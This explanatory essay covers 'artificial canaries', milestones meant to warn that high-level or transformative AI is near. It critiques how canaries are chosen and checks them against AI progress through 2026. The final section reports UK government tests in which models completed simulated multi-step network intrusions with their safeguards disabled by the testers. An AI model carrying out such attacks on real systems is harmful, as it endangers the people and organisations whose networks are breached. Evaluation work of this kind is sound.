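# Artificial canaries: early-warning milestones for AI progress

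## What is an artificial canary, and how is one found?

An artificial canary is a milestone in artificial intelligence (AI) research whose achievement warns that a larger development, named in advance, has become more likely or nearer. The term comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because bad air affected the birds before it affected people. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, used the image for AI in a magazine article in 2020. A procedure for deciding which milestones count as canaries followed later that year.

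Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed the procedure in *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a paper for a 2020 workshop on evaluating AI progress. Cremer then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Whittlestone at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They expanded the paper into a journal article, *Artificial Canaries* (2021), which Open Book Publishers reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024).

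A milestone here is a capability or technical advance that experts believe lies on the path to a particular event. It might be a new algorithm, the solution of a known problem (such as the large amount of data that deep learning needs), or success at an economically useful task such as summarising text. A canary is a milestone whose achievement should change expectations about the event, and most milestones are not canaries. A canary for one event may not be a canary for another, so a milestone that gives good warning of automation in one industry may give no warning of election interference.

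Cremer and Whittlestone were interested in transformative AI, meaning advances that could change society in significant and hard-to-reverse ways. In an earlier paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) called a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. They preferred "transformative" to "human-level" because a technology can have such effects without resembling a human mind or even being widely useful. Nuclear weapons, for example, permanently changed warfare and relations between great powers, though they have few other uses. The most extreme changes the term covers are comparable to the industrial revolution. Because the term is so broad, anyone looking for canaries must first choose a particular event within it.

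One such event is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cremer and Whittlestone defined it as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive abilities required for economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than in a well-known survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which defined HLMI as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But in a footnote to the workshop paper, Cremer and Whittlestone explained their own definition as the ability to do every task better than human workers, which is more than an average adult can do. They made clear that HLMI depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

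### Dates without reasons, measurements without priorities

The proposal was a response to two kinds of research on AI progress. The first was the expert survey, such as Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2075. A government official can learn from these figures roughly when to worry, but not what would have to happen first or what to look for next year.

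Cremer and Whittlestone also doubted the figures themselves. Survey questions were often ambiguous, the surveys defined expertise narrowly, and the respondents had no training in quantitative forecasting. Experts disagreed widely, and their probabilities didn't show whose reasons were better or what evidence would change anyone's mind.

Later surveys support the complaint about ambiguity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discussed a large survey in which the median date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The HLMI date was thirteen years earlier than in a survey from the year before. The question about labour covers deployment as well as ability, but deployment alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a gap of 69 years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues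 also found that framing a single definition differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

The complaint that surveys omit reasons holds less well today. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words that panel members had written to explain their forecasts. The analysis shows much of why experts disagree, but readers must still work out which advances depend on which others.

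The second kind of research tracked progress as it happened. Examples in 2021 included the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, and Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software. These projects had plenty of near-term measurements, which surveys lacked, but they did not systematically try to identify which measurements mattered most for anyone preparing for transformative AI. The closest predecessor of the canary method was a 2019 framework by Ross Gruetzemacher, who wanted to combine maps of how milestones relate to one another with the Delphi technique, in which a group of experts revise their judgements over several rounds.

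Both complaints reflect an older problem in the control of technology, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People cannot easily foresee a technology's effects before it is deployed or change them once it is entrenched. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted to direct attention to the interval in between, when an application is close enough to deployment for governments and citizens to influence it but its effects have not yet appeared. A canary is meant to mark the start of that interval.

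### Asking experts what their methods cannot do

The method has three steps: experts name milestones, map which milestones enable which others, and select as canaries those that the largest number of others depend on. It assumes that capabilities arrive in a sequence and that a few of them unlock many more. Cremer and Whittlestone offered precedents from biology and from AI. Some researchers think that a musical form of communication made grammar possible in early humans. In AI, multi-layered networks and stochastic gradient descent (repeated small adjustments to a network that reduce its errors) arguably laid the foundation for fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. These cases are plausible, but people identified them after the fact, and the canary method requires experts to identify such capabilities before anyone has built them.

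Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the steps with voter manipulation. The event is an advance that would make it cheaper or more effective to manipulate elections with algorithms. The people who try this know best what currently prevents it: managers of online political campaigns, consulting firms that sell influence over public opinion, and government organisations that run fake accounts. A researcher would interview them and collect a list of technical limits. One might be that social bots, the automated accounts that pose as people, converse so badly that targets notice they are talking to a machine and leave before they can be persuaded.

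In the paper's example, bot fluency is assumed to be the bottleneck, so the next group of experts comes from the study of language. Specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, know the technical barriers to building a convincing bot. Developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists know the order in which linguistic skills usually appear in children and animals. Together they list the milestones and arrange them in a graph. A moderator draws out their reasoning, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Finally, they look for canaries, the milestones on which most others depend. The paper's example of a canary is sentiment analysis, the ability to detect the attitude or emotion in a piece of text. Regulators who accepted this canary could monitor research on sentiment analysis or restrict access to it.

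Nobody carried out these interviews, held this workshop or drew a graph from which sentiment analysis emerged. The example shows the form of a result and how much depends on the assumption in the middle. If the real obstacle to manipulating voters were the cost of creating accounts that platforms do not delete, every milestone on the language experts' map could be reached without much change in the risk.

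Cremer and Whittlestone advised asking experts about the limitations of current AI, rather than asking machine learning researchers which milestones lie on the path to HLMI. No one has yet built HLMI, so a researcher who describes the path to it is speculating outside his or her expertise. But the researcher knows first-hand where today's methods fail, and a psychologist knows which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers can then turn each limitation into a milestone. For example, the complaint that deep learning needs too many examples becomes "efficient learning", the ability to learn from small amounts of data. Cremer had used this approach in 25 interviews about the limits of deep learning, and she and Whittlestone drew on those interviews for their HLMI example.

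This is a sensible way to use expertise, but the limitations experts list depend on the methods now in use. Some may be obstacles on any route to the event, while others may disappear when researchers change methods, or may turn out not to matter. The interview answers don't show which are which. The workshop paper also warns that machine learning researchers may exaggerate the importance of their own areas, and that people from other disciplines may not know what current systems can do. Mixing disciplines helps only if these two errors don't bias the results in the same direction.

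### Drawing the arrows

In the second step, the experts connect the milestones in a causal graph. An arrow from A to B means, at minimum, that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The experts in each study may choose a stricter meaning, for instance that B is impossible without A. They can draw individual graphs and merge them in discussion, or build one graph together from the beginning. The exercise is meant to make people state beliefs about how milestones depend on each other that they normally leave unspoken.

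In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone favoured the fuzzy cognitive map, a kind of causal graph that Bart Kosko had introduced in 1986. "Fuzzy" means that things can be partly true. Each node has a state between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it is present, so a capability can stand at 0.4. Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. A positive weight means that more of the cause produces more of the effect, and a negative weight means that it produces less. The further a weight is from 0, the stronger the influence. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) gives the example of an arrow from stress to depression with a weight of 0.5.

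With states and weights in place, a computer can run the map forward. In the standard version, the next state of a node comes from this rule:

next state of B = f(sum over all causes of B of: state of the cause × weight of its arrow)

Here f is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If stress is 0.8, it adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the sum for depression. The computer repeats the calculation for every node at each step. The states may settle, fall into a repeating cycle, or keep changing without a pattern.

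Researchers can also combine several experts' maps into one. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, describe the usual procedure, which takes a weighted average of the experts' arrows. If an expert left out a node, its arrows count as zero for that expert. For example, if one of two equally trusted experts gives the arrow from A to B a weight of 0.8 and the other never thought of B, the combined arrow has a weight of 0.4. This is awkward for a canary study because an expert who overlooks a milestone weakens its arrows exactly as much as one who considers them and finds no connection.

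Cremer and Whittlestone did none of this arithmetic because they considered the milestones too abstract for numbers to mean much. They called their map of the path to HLMI a fuzzy cognitive map, but it was a plain diagram of positive arrows without weights. A year later, they neither favoured nor excluded quantitative maps, and warned that numbers might suggest a false certainty for very broad questions. That caution is reasonable, but without weights, strong and weak dependences each count as one arrow in the last step.

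### Choosing the canaries

The 2020 paper counted a milestone as a canary if it had significantly more outgoing arrows than the others. The 2021 article also counted bottlenecks, which are milestones that must come first because no other path leads to a later, highly significant one. Experts and organisers decide how many arrows are "significant". The authors suggested a low threshold because it is better to watch a few milestones unnecessarily than to miss an important one.

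A small graph of invented capabilities shows why the addition was necessary. P enables Q, R and S. T enables R and U. Q, R, S and U all lead to V, and only V leads to the event. The last column of the table shows what happens if the experts later divide U into three sub-skills, each enabled by T and each leading to V.

| Milestone | Leads to | Outgoing arrows | Outgoing arrows after dividing U |
|---|---|---|---|
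| P | Q, R, S | 3 | 3 |
| T | R, U | 2 | 4 |
| Q | V | 1 | 1 |
| R | V | 1 | 1 |
| S | V | 1 | 1 |
| U | V | 1 | 1 for each sub-skill |
| V | the event | 1 | 1 |

P is the canary under the 2020 rule because it has three arrows. V is not selected because it has only one, even though every route to the event goes through V. An observer who relied on the arrow count alone could watch P closely and miss V. The 2021 rule selects both P and V.

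In the last column, the experts have divided U, so T has four arrows (one to R and three to the parts of U) and overtakes P. The canary has changed from P to T only because the experts described one part of the graph in more detail. No capability has become easier or harder to reach. The same change happens if we count every milestone downstream instead of just the immediate neighbours. On that count, P leads by four to three before the division, and T leads by five to four afterwards.

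The same difficulty arises in Cremer and Whittlestone's own graph. Their interviewees named representation, variable binding and disentanglement as separate limitations, but the two researchers drew them as a single node because they seemed closely related. They may well have been right, but a merged node has the arrows of all its parts, and other researchers could have kept the three apart. The 2021 article explicitly allows researchers to break any node into components.

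Weights would partly solve this problem. If T's arrow to U had a weight of 0.6, the experts could give each of the three new arrows a weight of 0.2, and T's total would stay the same. But a weight in a fuzzy cognitive map expresses how strongly one thing influences another, and experts could reasonably believe that T enables each sub-skill as strongly as it enabled the whole. They would then give each arrow a weight of 0.6, which would inflate T's total again.

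Bottlenecks are less affected by this kind of change, because every path still runs through V however finely the experts divide U. But calling V a bottleneck means claiming that no path avoids it, which is hard for experts to know about technology nobody has built. A single unforeseen route from R straight to the event would make the claim false.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged part of the problem. They wrote that poorly understood milestones probably consist of several sub-milestones, and that later revisions could add connections and turn an ordinary node into a canary. They treated this as uncertainty that more research and a wider range of experts would reduce. In the invented graph, however, the experts may be certain of every arrow and still get different canaries from two equally correct descriptions.

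They answered the broader doubt, whether anyone should trust such a map, more convincingly by pointing out that researchers already rely on maps of this kind. A scientist who chooses one project over another is judging that it will make more later work possible, usually based on a map that stays in the scientist's head. Once a group writes its map down, others can dispute and correct it. They thought that governments would otherwise, realistically, have to do without foresight or depend on the ad hoc estimates of individual scholars, which they expected to be wrong more often than a group's structured judgement. They added that only a trial, with predictions checked against the progress of research, could show how accurate the method is.

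That is a good argument for drawing the map, and it works best when the arrows have a strict meaning. If an arrow means that P is necessary for R, and R arrives when P has not, the arrow is wrong and the group can delete it. The same observation would not refute an arrow that means only that P makes R more likely. No laboratory result could settle how many parts U should be divided into. The group would have to agree on the size of a milestone before anyone counted arrows, and neither paper has a rule for that.

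## Which canaries were named, and what has happened to them?

The canaries for HLMI came from interviews between 2019 and early 2020, in which Cremer asked 25 researchers what limited deep learning as a route to HLMI. Eight worked in machine learning and seven in computer science, specialising in AI. The others were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and used open questions, such as what deep learning would never be able to do, or why software could not yet write the discussion section of a scientific paper. Cremer chose people for the variety of their arguments, so the results don't show how common any view was. She did all the interviewing and coding alone, and 23 of the 25 interviewees were white men.

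The interviewees named 40 limitations. Cremer kept their terms, so the list ranges from narrow faults, such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that cause a network to make errors), to broad ones, such as the absence of conscious perception. All 25 interviewees thought deep learning useful, but they disagreed about how many of its limitations were serious. Cremer traced their disagreement to five open questions: whether neural networks form abstract representations, whether their ability to generalise justifies optimism, whether they can or need to build causal models of the world, whether planning will emerge from training in complex enough environments, and whether a system must learn by intervening in the real world.

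Pessimists saw missing abilities, such as grammar, as signs that deep learning lacked some essential insight. Optimists thought that networks would acquire these abilities with more data and computing power, or that HLMI did not require them. If a milestone requires a new insight, someone will probably publish that insight, but a milestone that only requires scale may appear in a larger network without anyone having aimed for it.

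### Three candidates

The canary papers list 34 milestones from these interviews, including common sense, object permanence, causal reasoning and the ability to estimate uncertainty. Cremer and Whittlestone mapped the relationships between these milestones without the experts, and described the result as one of many possible maps. An earlier survey had found that experts considered many different relationships between AI milestones plausible. Cremer and Whittlestone picked two canaries from their map in 2020 and added a third in 2021.

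One canary was representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement. Variable binding means attaching a symbol to something so that the symbol can be reused. It lets a reader of "Anna gave Ben the key" say who has the key, whatever the names are. Disentanglement means representing the parts of an observation separately, such as a cup's colour and its shape, so that a new combination is still recognisable. Cremer and Whittlestone expected such representations to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

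The next canary was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that a system can later retrieve, revise and use in new situations. Positing unobservables was added in 2021. This is the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as the number of objects in it or what a person intends. On the map, it depends on concept formation and leads to causal reasoning.

Only flexible memory received an arrow-by-arrow explanation. It has one incoming arrow and five outgoing ones.

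| Arrow | Cremer and Whittlestone's reason |
|---|---|
| Representation → flexible memory | Raw input is too large to store, so memory needs compact, abstract representations |
| Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To revise old knowledge, a system has to retrieve and alter it |
| Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | When the data keep changing, a system has to modify what it stored earlier |
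| Flexible memory → continual learning | Learning over a long time needs the same storage, retrieval and modification |
| Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments | When rewards come long after actions, a system has to remember what it did and update its best guess about what works |
| Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | To compare a new case with an old one, a system has to retrieve a representation of the old one |

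An arrow on this map officially means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on the next more likely. The reasons in the table imply a stronger link, because they describe memory as necessary for the later abilities. If they are right, flexible memory should arrive before the five milestones its arrows point to.

### Mathematics arrived and memory did not

In 2021 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that the interviews behind the list predated GPT-3, a large language model (a network that learns to predict text) that OpenAI released in 2020. Gwern had argued that scale alone would produce many new abilities, and thought some of the interviewees' remarks were already obsolete. Cremer replied that she wanted readers to engage with the position opposite to their own, and that none of the positions rested on only a few papers. She doubted that a year of progress had settled the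 matter, partly because both sides held some views that no evidence could yet refute.

Gwern's doubts were justified for language and mathematics. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two OpenAI models out of ten on each of ten abilities that psychologists test in people. GPT-4 (2023) got six for reading and writing and four for mathematics, while GPT-5 (2025) got ten for both. GPT-5's reading and writing score is about as strong evidence as any test could give that AI has reached two more of the 34 milestones, grammar and reading comprehension.

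AI has clearly reached the mathematical milestone, which went beyond good marks to include developing and searching for proofs. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (2026). In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's newest models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

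But Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero points for long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as remembering the gist of a story or continuing to apply a user's correction. A year later, in October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static, and proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model would learn new facts without forgetting old ones.

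Several groups tested in 2026 whether AI systems improve with experience. One of the six tasks that Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set their systems was to answer 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels, using as few exploratory queries as possible. A system that works out the labels early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, some of the labels change, and the system has to discard part of what it has learned. The researchers ran each system with and without access to its own history and calculated its gain:

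gain = (score with history − score without history) / (maximum score − score without history)

A system that scores 0.40 without history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history in the prompt, gained 25.4%, more than systems with purpose-built memories. Agents often held on to wrong early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

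*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers newer models. Its 120 professional tasks have five levels each, and the later levels build on experience from the earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures reflect both learning and ordinary competence, because an agent can also fail a level that is too hard for it.

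*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested memorising separately from generalising. Systems solved visual puzzles with hidden rules, and each example they requested and each wrong answer used up part of a feedback budget. Familiar puzzles came back with new inputs, and a final test used 100 puzzles with rules the systems had not seen. On these unfamiliar puzzles, the systems' own stored notes reduced the feedback they used by little or nothing. When the researchers instead changed the model's weights (the numbers inside a network that training adjusts), a small model used 29% less of its feedback budget. That model had a stronger one to imitate, so it was not learning on its own, and most of the experiments used small models. Even so, the contrast suggests that keeping notes in a file, as many current agents do to remember things, is a poor substitute for learning.

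Flexible memory and continual learning are therefore both unfinished, as expected from the map. The proofs don't contradict the map either, because Cremer and Whittlestone did not describe memory as a prerequisite for mathematics. But AI came much closer to HLMI anyway, which is harder to reconcile with the map. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in a 2025 paper of that name, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

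The index is only a rough proxy for HLMI, because freelance projects are only part of economically relevant work and the index uses a professional's standard, which is higher than the average adult's standard in the definition of HLMI. But a canary for HLMI should give warning of a rise this large in thirteen months. The score for long-term memory was zero when the rise began, so watching it would have given no advance warning.

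### Why the canaries gave no clear signal

Some of the arrows may have been wrong, most plausibly the one from flexible memory to brittle environments. A freelance project involves many steps before anyone accepts or rejects the result, and agents now complete a good share of such projects without the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues looked for. The agents can keep a record of the job in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Analogical reasoning is a similar case, because GPT-5 scored seven out of ten on the nearest ability that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, solving unfamiliar problems on the spot, but zero on memory storage.

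Cremer and Whittlestone's definition of flexible memory leaves open whether a model's context window counts. One defense of these two arrows is that it does, since a model can retrieve what is in the window and apply it to something new. But in that case the canary was reached very early, because language models showed in 2020 that they could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, before Cremer and Whittlestone had published their journal article. If only lasting changes count, the canary has still not been reached at the end of 2026.

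For variable binding there is a better explanation than a wrong arrow. Networks seem to have acquired it during training, and researchers found it only when they looked inside. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) studied how a model keeps track of facts such as "Anna lives in Rome and Ben lives in Oslo". The model's internal representations are lists of numbers, or vectors, and the researchers proposed that it marks each pair with matching tags:

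representation of the person = vector for the name + person tag k

representation of the city = vector for the city + city tag k

Anna and Rome would both carry tags with k = 1, and Ben and Oslo would carry tags with k = 2. When the researchers swapped the two cities' tags, the model connected each city with the wrong person, which is good evidence that it uses the tags.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) later tracked how the ability developed in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, as it learned to work out the value of a variable in short programs. The network first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured the variables that appeared first. Finally, it learned to trace each variable to its value systematically, without a component built specially for this.

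*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that in a model that reads code, all the occurrences of one variable form a tight cluster, separate from the other variables and independent of the surrounding code. This is weaker evidence for disentanglement than the exchange of tags, because the researchers first trained a separate classifier to find the numbers that best predict which variable is which. The model may not use every pattern that such a classifier can find.

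So the optimists in Cremer's interviews were largely right about this milestone, and the arrows from representation to grammar and mathematics may be right too. But the milestone failed as an early warning of grammar, because GPT-3 was already writing fluent text in 2020, three years before the study of tags showed that the milestone had been reached.

The lack of a test explains more of the record than wrong arrows or unnoticed progress. If a test for variable binding had existed in 2020, researchers could have run it on each new model and noticed when one passed. Without a test for flexible memory, nobody can say whether that milestone has been reached, partly reached or not reached at all. The 2026 benchmarks do not settle this, because they measure different things. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods on new subject areas, on facts that change over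 time and on experience that builds up over many interactions, and concluded that continual learning "is not a single capability". A single node for continual learning does not show the differences it found. Methods that improve the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, coped best with changing facts but was sensitive to unreliable rewards.

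Whether the canary of positing unobservables has been reached also depends on which evidence counts. Anthropic's new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which requires concepts that can't be shown in a picture. But Cremer and Whittlestone defined the ability in terms of visual scenes, and GPT-5 scored only four out of ten for visual processing.

### Etzioni's tasks

Etzioni's 2020 article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, named more concrete canaries: AI that formulates its own learning problems, self-driving cars, AI doctors, and a substantive dialogue with a voice assistant on a rich topic.

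AI has clearly reached the dialogue canary. Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa did not know, and Etzioni doubted that the assistant could tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. Even then, a language model called GPT-2 had raised the best score on puzzles of this type from 63% to 71%, compared with about 92% for people, as a reader of the blog post *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence…"* pointed out. Current chatbots handle such sentences easily and can discuss a difficult subject for hours.

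But in *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), a conversation published by Stanford HAI, Etzioni said that no canary had yet fallen. He thought GPT-3 was fluent but did not understand a sentence as a ten-year-old does. To test a machine's intelligence seriously, he would start with the full SAT, the American university entrance exam, including the essays. That was a reasonable request, and GPT-3 did make large errors. His response also shows that people can disagree about whether a canary is falling, even one as simple as conversation.

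The AI doctor milestone has been partly achieved. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both had to ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This goes far beyond the image analysis that Etzioni had dismissed as a narrow part of the job. However, he also wanted an AI doctor to deal with complications, consult colleagues and manage unexpected circumstances, and simulated diagnosis covers only part of that.

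Self-driving cars have met Etzioni's standard in some places, at most. He asked for human-level driving, including in rare situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by 2025 it was operating in several American cities. Its cars stay inside areas the company has prepared, while a licensed driver can use an unfamiliar road in another country.

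Etzioni thought formulating learning problems was the most interesting of the four canaries. He compared machine learning to baby penguins that eat the fish their parents catch. People chose the problem, labelled the data and defined success, and the machine did only the last part of the work. AI agents now do much more of it. In the tasks of *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), they form hypotheses about how to model a problem, write and run the code, generate several solutions and select one. People still supply the problem. *Continual Learning Exam* describes five tiers of autonomy in learning, and an agent reaches the highest only when it sets its own research goals. It places systems such as Codex and Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with signs of the second, in which an agent decides what to learn from its experience. On this assessment, AI systems do not yet set their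 own research goals, so they have not reached the part of this canary that mattered most to Etzioni.

Concrete tasks made better canaries than cognitive faculties in one important way, because people could see when AI had achieved them. Anyone could notice that chatbots could hold a conversation without looking inside a network, and the physicians' scores made Microsoft's result easy to interpret. However, AI may achieve a task only late on the path to human-level AI. According to the blog post, an AI able to do a doctor's whole job would indeed be a sign of human-level AI, but human-level AI would by then be close. A faculty such as variable binding comes much earlier on that path and could in principle give more warning, provided that someone can detect it.

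Experts can combine the two kinds of canary by attaching a task to each faculty. In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone suggested creating benchmarks for canaries after using the map to identify them. Judging by the record of flexible memory, it may be better to do this earlier, while the experts are still drawing the arrows. They might agree, for example, that flexible memory has arrived when a system achieves an 80% gain on tasks like those of Asawa and colleagues. They would then have to ask whether mathematics, freelance work or HLMI depends on that result, and would probably remove some of the arrows.

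## Would a warning come in time, and would anyone act on it?

Etzioni meant his canaries to reassure people. If AI reached one of these milestones, he wrote, there would be "ample time" before human-level AI to design robust off-switches and decide which red lines AI must not cross. Until then, he thought, talk of superintelligence distracted from existing problems such as discrimination in credit scoring and AI's effect on employment.

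In the blog post *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Etzioni's canaries but not the conclusion, because he expected human-level AI to be close by the time AI reached those milestones. He also thought that preparation could take many years, and that Etzioni made it sound much easier than it was. He compared waiting for a canary to refusing to fund a public health agency until a local epidemic had begun to spread.

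The two men disagreed about lead time, the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Whether a given lead time is long enough depends on two other durations:

time to spare = lead time − time to notice the milestone − time to prepare

Suppose AI doctors arrive three years before human-level AI, people need six months to agree that they have arrived, and preparation takes five years. People who waited for this canary before preparing would finish 2.5 years too late (3 − 0.5 − 5 = −2.5). To be ready in time, they would have had to start two years before AI doctors arrived. Etzioni gave no figure for any of these three periods. Noticing that a milestone has been reached can also take a long time, as it did with variable binding.

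Cremer and Whittlestone conceded that their method assumes a lag between milestones in which governments can act. They expected the lag to vary, and said that reaching a canary could sometimes lead to very rapid progress on the milestones after it. Their graph has no timescales, and they suggested that later studies add them. This would be difficult, because the time between milestones depends on how much money, computing power and talent people put into reaching the next one. Their selection rule also doesn't favour early milestones. In the invented graph used earlier to explain the rule, the bottleneck V is the milestone least likely to be bypassed, but it gives the shortest warning because it is the last step before the event.

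### Smoke and fire alarms

An early warning is useless if nobody reacts to it. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody was likely to react. He began with an experiment, published by Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968, in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm and watch the others, who are doing the same.

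A fire alarm solves this problem, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. When it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would have no such alarm. There might be plenty of signs that AGI was close, but people could always dispute them.

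One of Yudkowsky's reasons applies directly to canaries. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be those whose difficulty people have most overestimated. Some people had expected that a computer would need progress towards AGI to become world chess champion, but when Deep Blue won in 1997, observers learned more about chess than about AGI. Anyone who wants to dismiss a canary after AI reaches it can likewise say that it taught us more about the task than about AGI. Yudkowsky also predicted that if one person proposed an alarm, the next would propose a completely different one. Etzioni's list and the canary paper's list came out within months of each other in 2020, and they had no canary in common.

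Agreeing in advance on a canary and a test for it answers part of this argument, because people who have done so cannot so easily decide afterwards that the milestone was trivial. But the agreement has to include the people whose reaction matters, and a panel of experts in a workshop may have no influence over a company or a ministry. It also has to cover the response, just as people leave a building when the alarm rings partly because they have practised and know where to go. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who wanted to wait should have a schedule of what to do and when, and that people without one were procrastinating.

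He would not have expected a schedule to be enough, because he argued that institutions that ignore a distant danger will not suddenly become competent when it comes closer. Events in cybersecurity in 2026 partly test this claim, since the milestones were measurable and at least one developer had written down its response beforehand.

### Less than five months in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones. Completing it requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model averaged 22 steps across its attempts. Because the network was poorly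 defended, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one, and it planned harder tests.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest of these.

| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reported success | April 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Small but hardened, with no deliberately planted way in |
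| Defences during the test | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection, but no human or AI responders |
| Successful models | Claude Mythos Preview, in 3 of 10 attempts | GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 |

Zero Energy was still easier than a real target in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats: the testers had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, the software lacked recent updates, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range did distinguish between models. The cost of success also fell, from a median of $429 per run with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

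If the April result is the canary, the warning came less than five months before a model with this ability was in public use, behind safeguards, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That lead time is shorter than the almost eight months between the first result and the second. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, about as long as the whole warning period. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

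People did use the time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners working on defence, through Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the UK government tried out frontier models in its own cyber defence. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months rather than years. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had since issued security updates at record rates.

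The restricted release could delay wider access only while other developers lacked a comparable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI estimated that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind in cyber ability in 2025. It later measured a smaller lag, but could not say whether these models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

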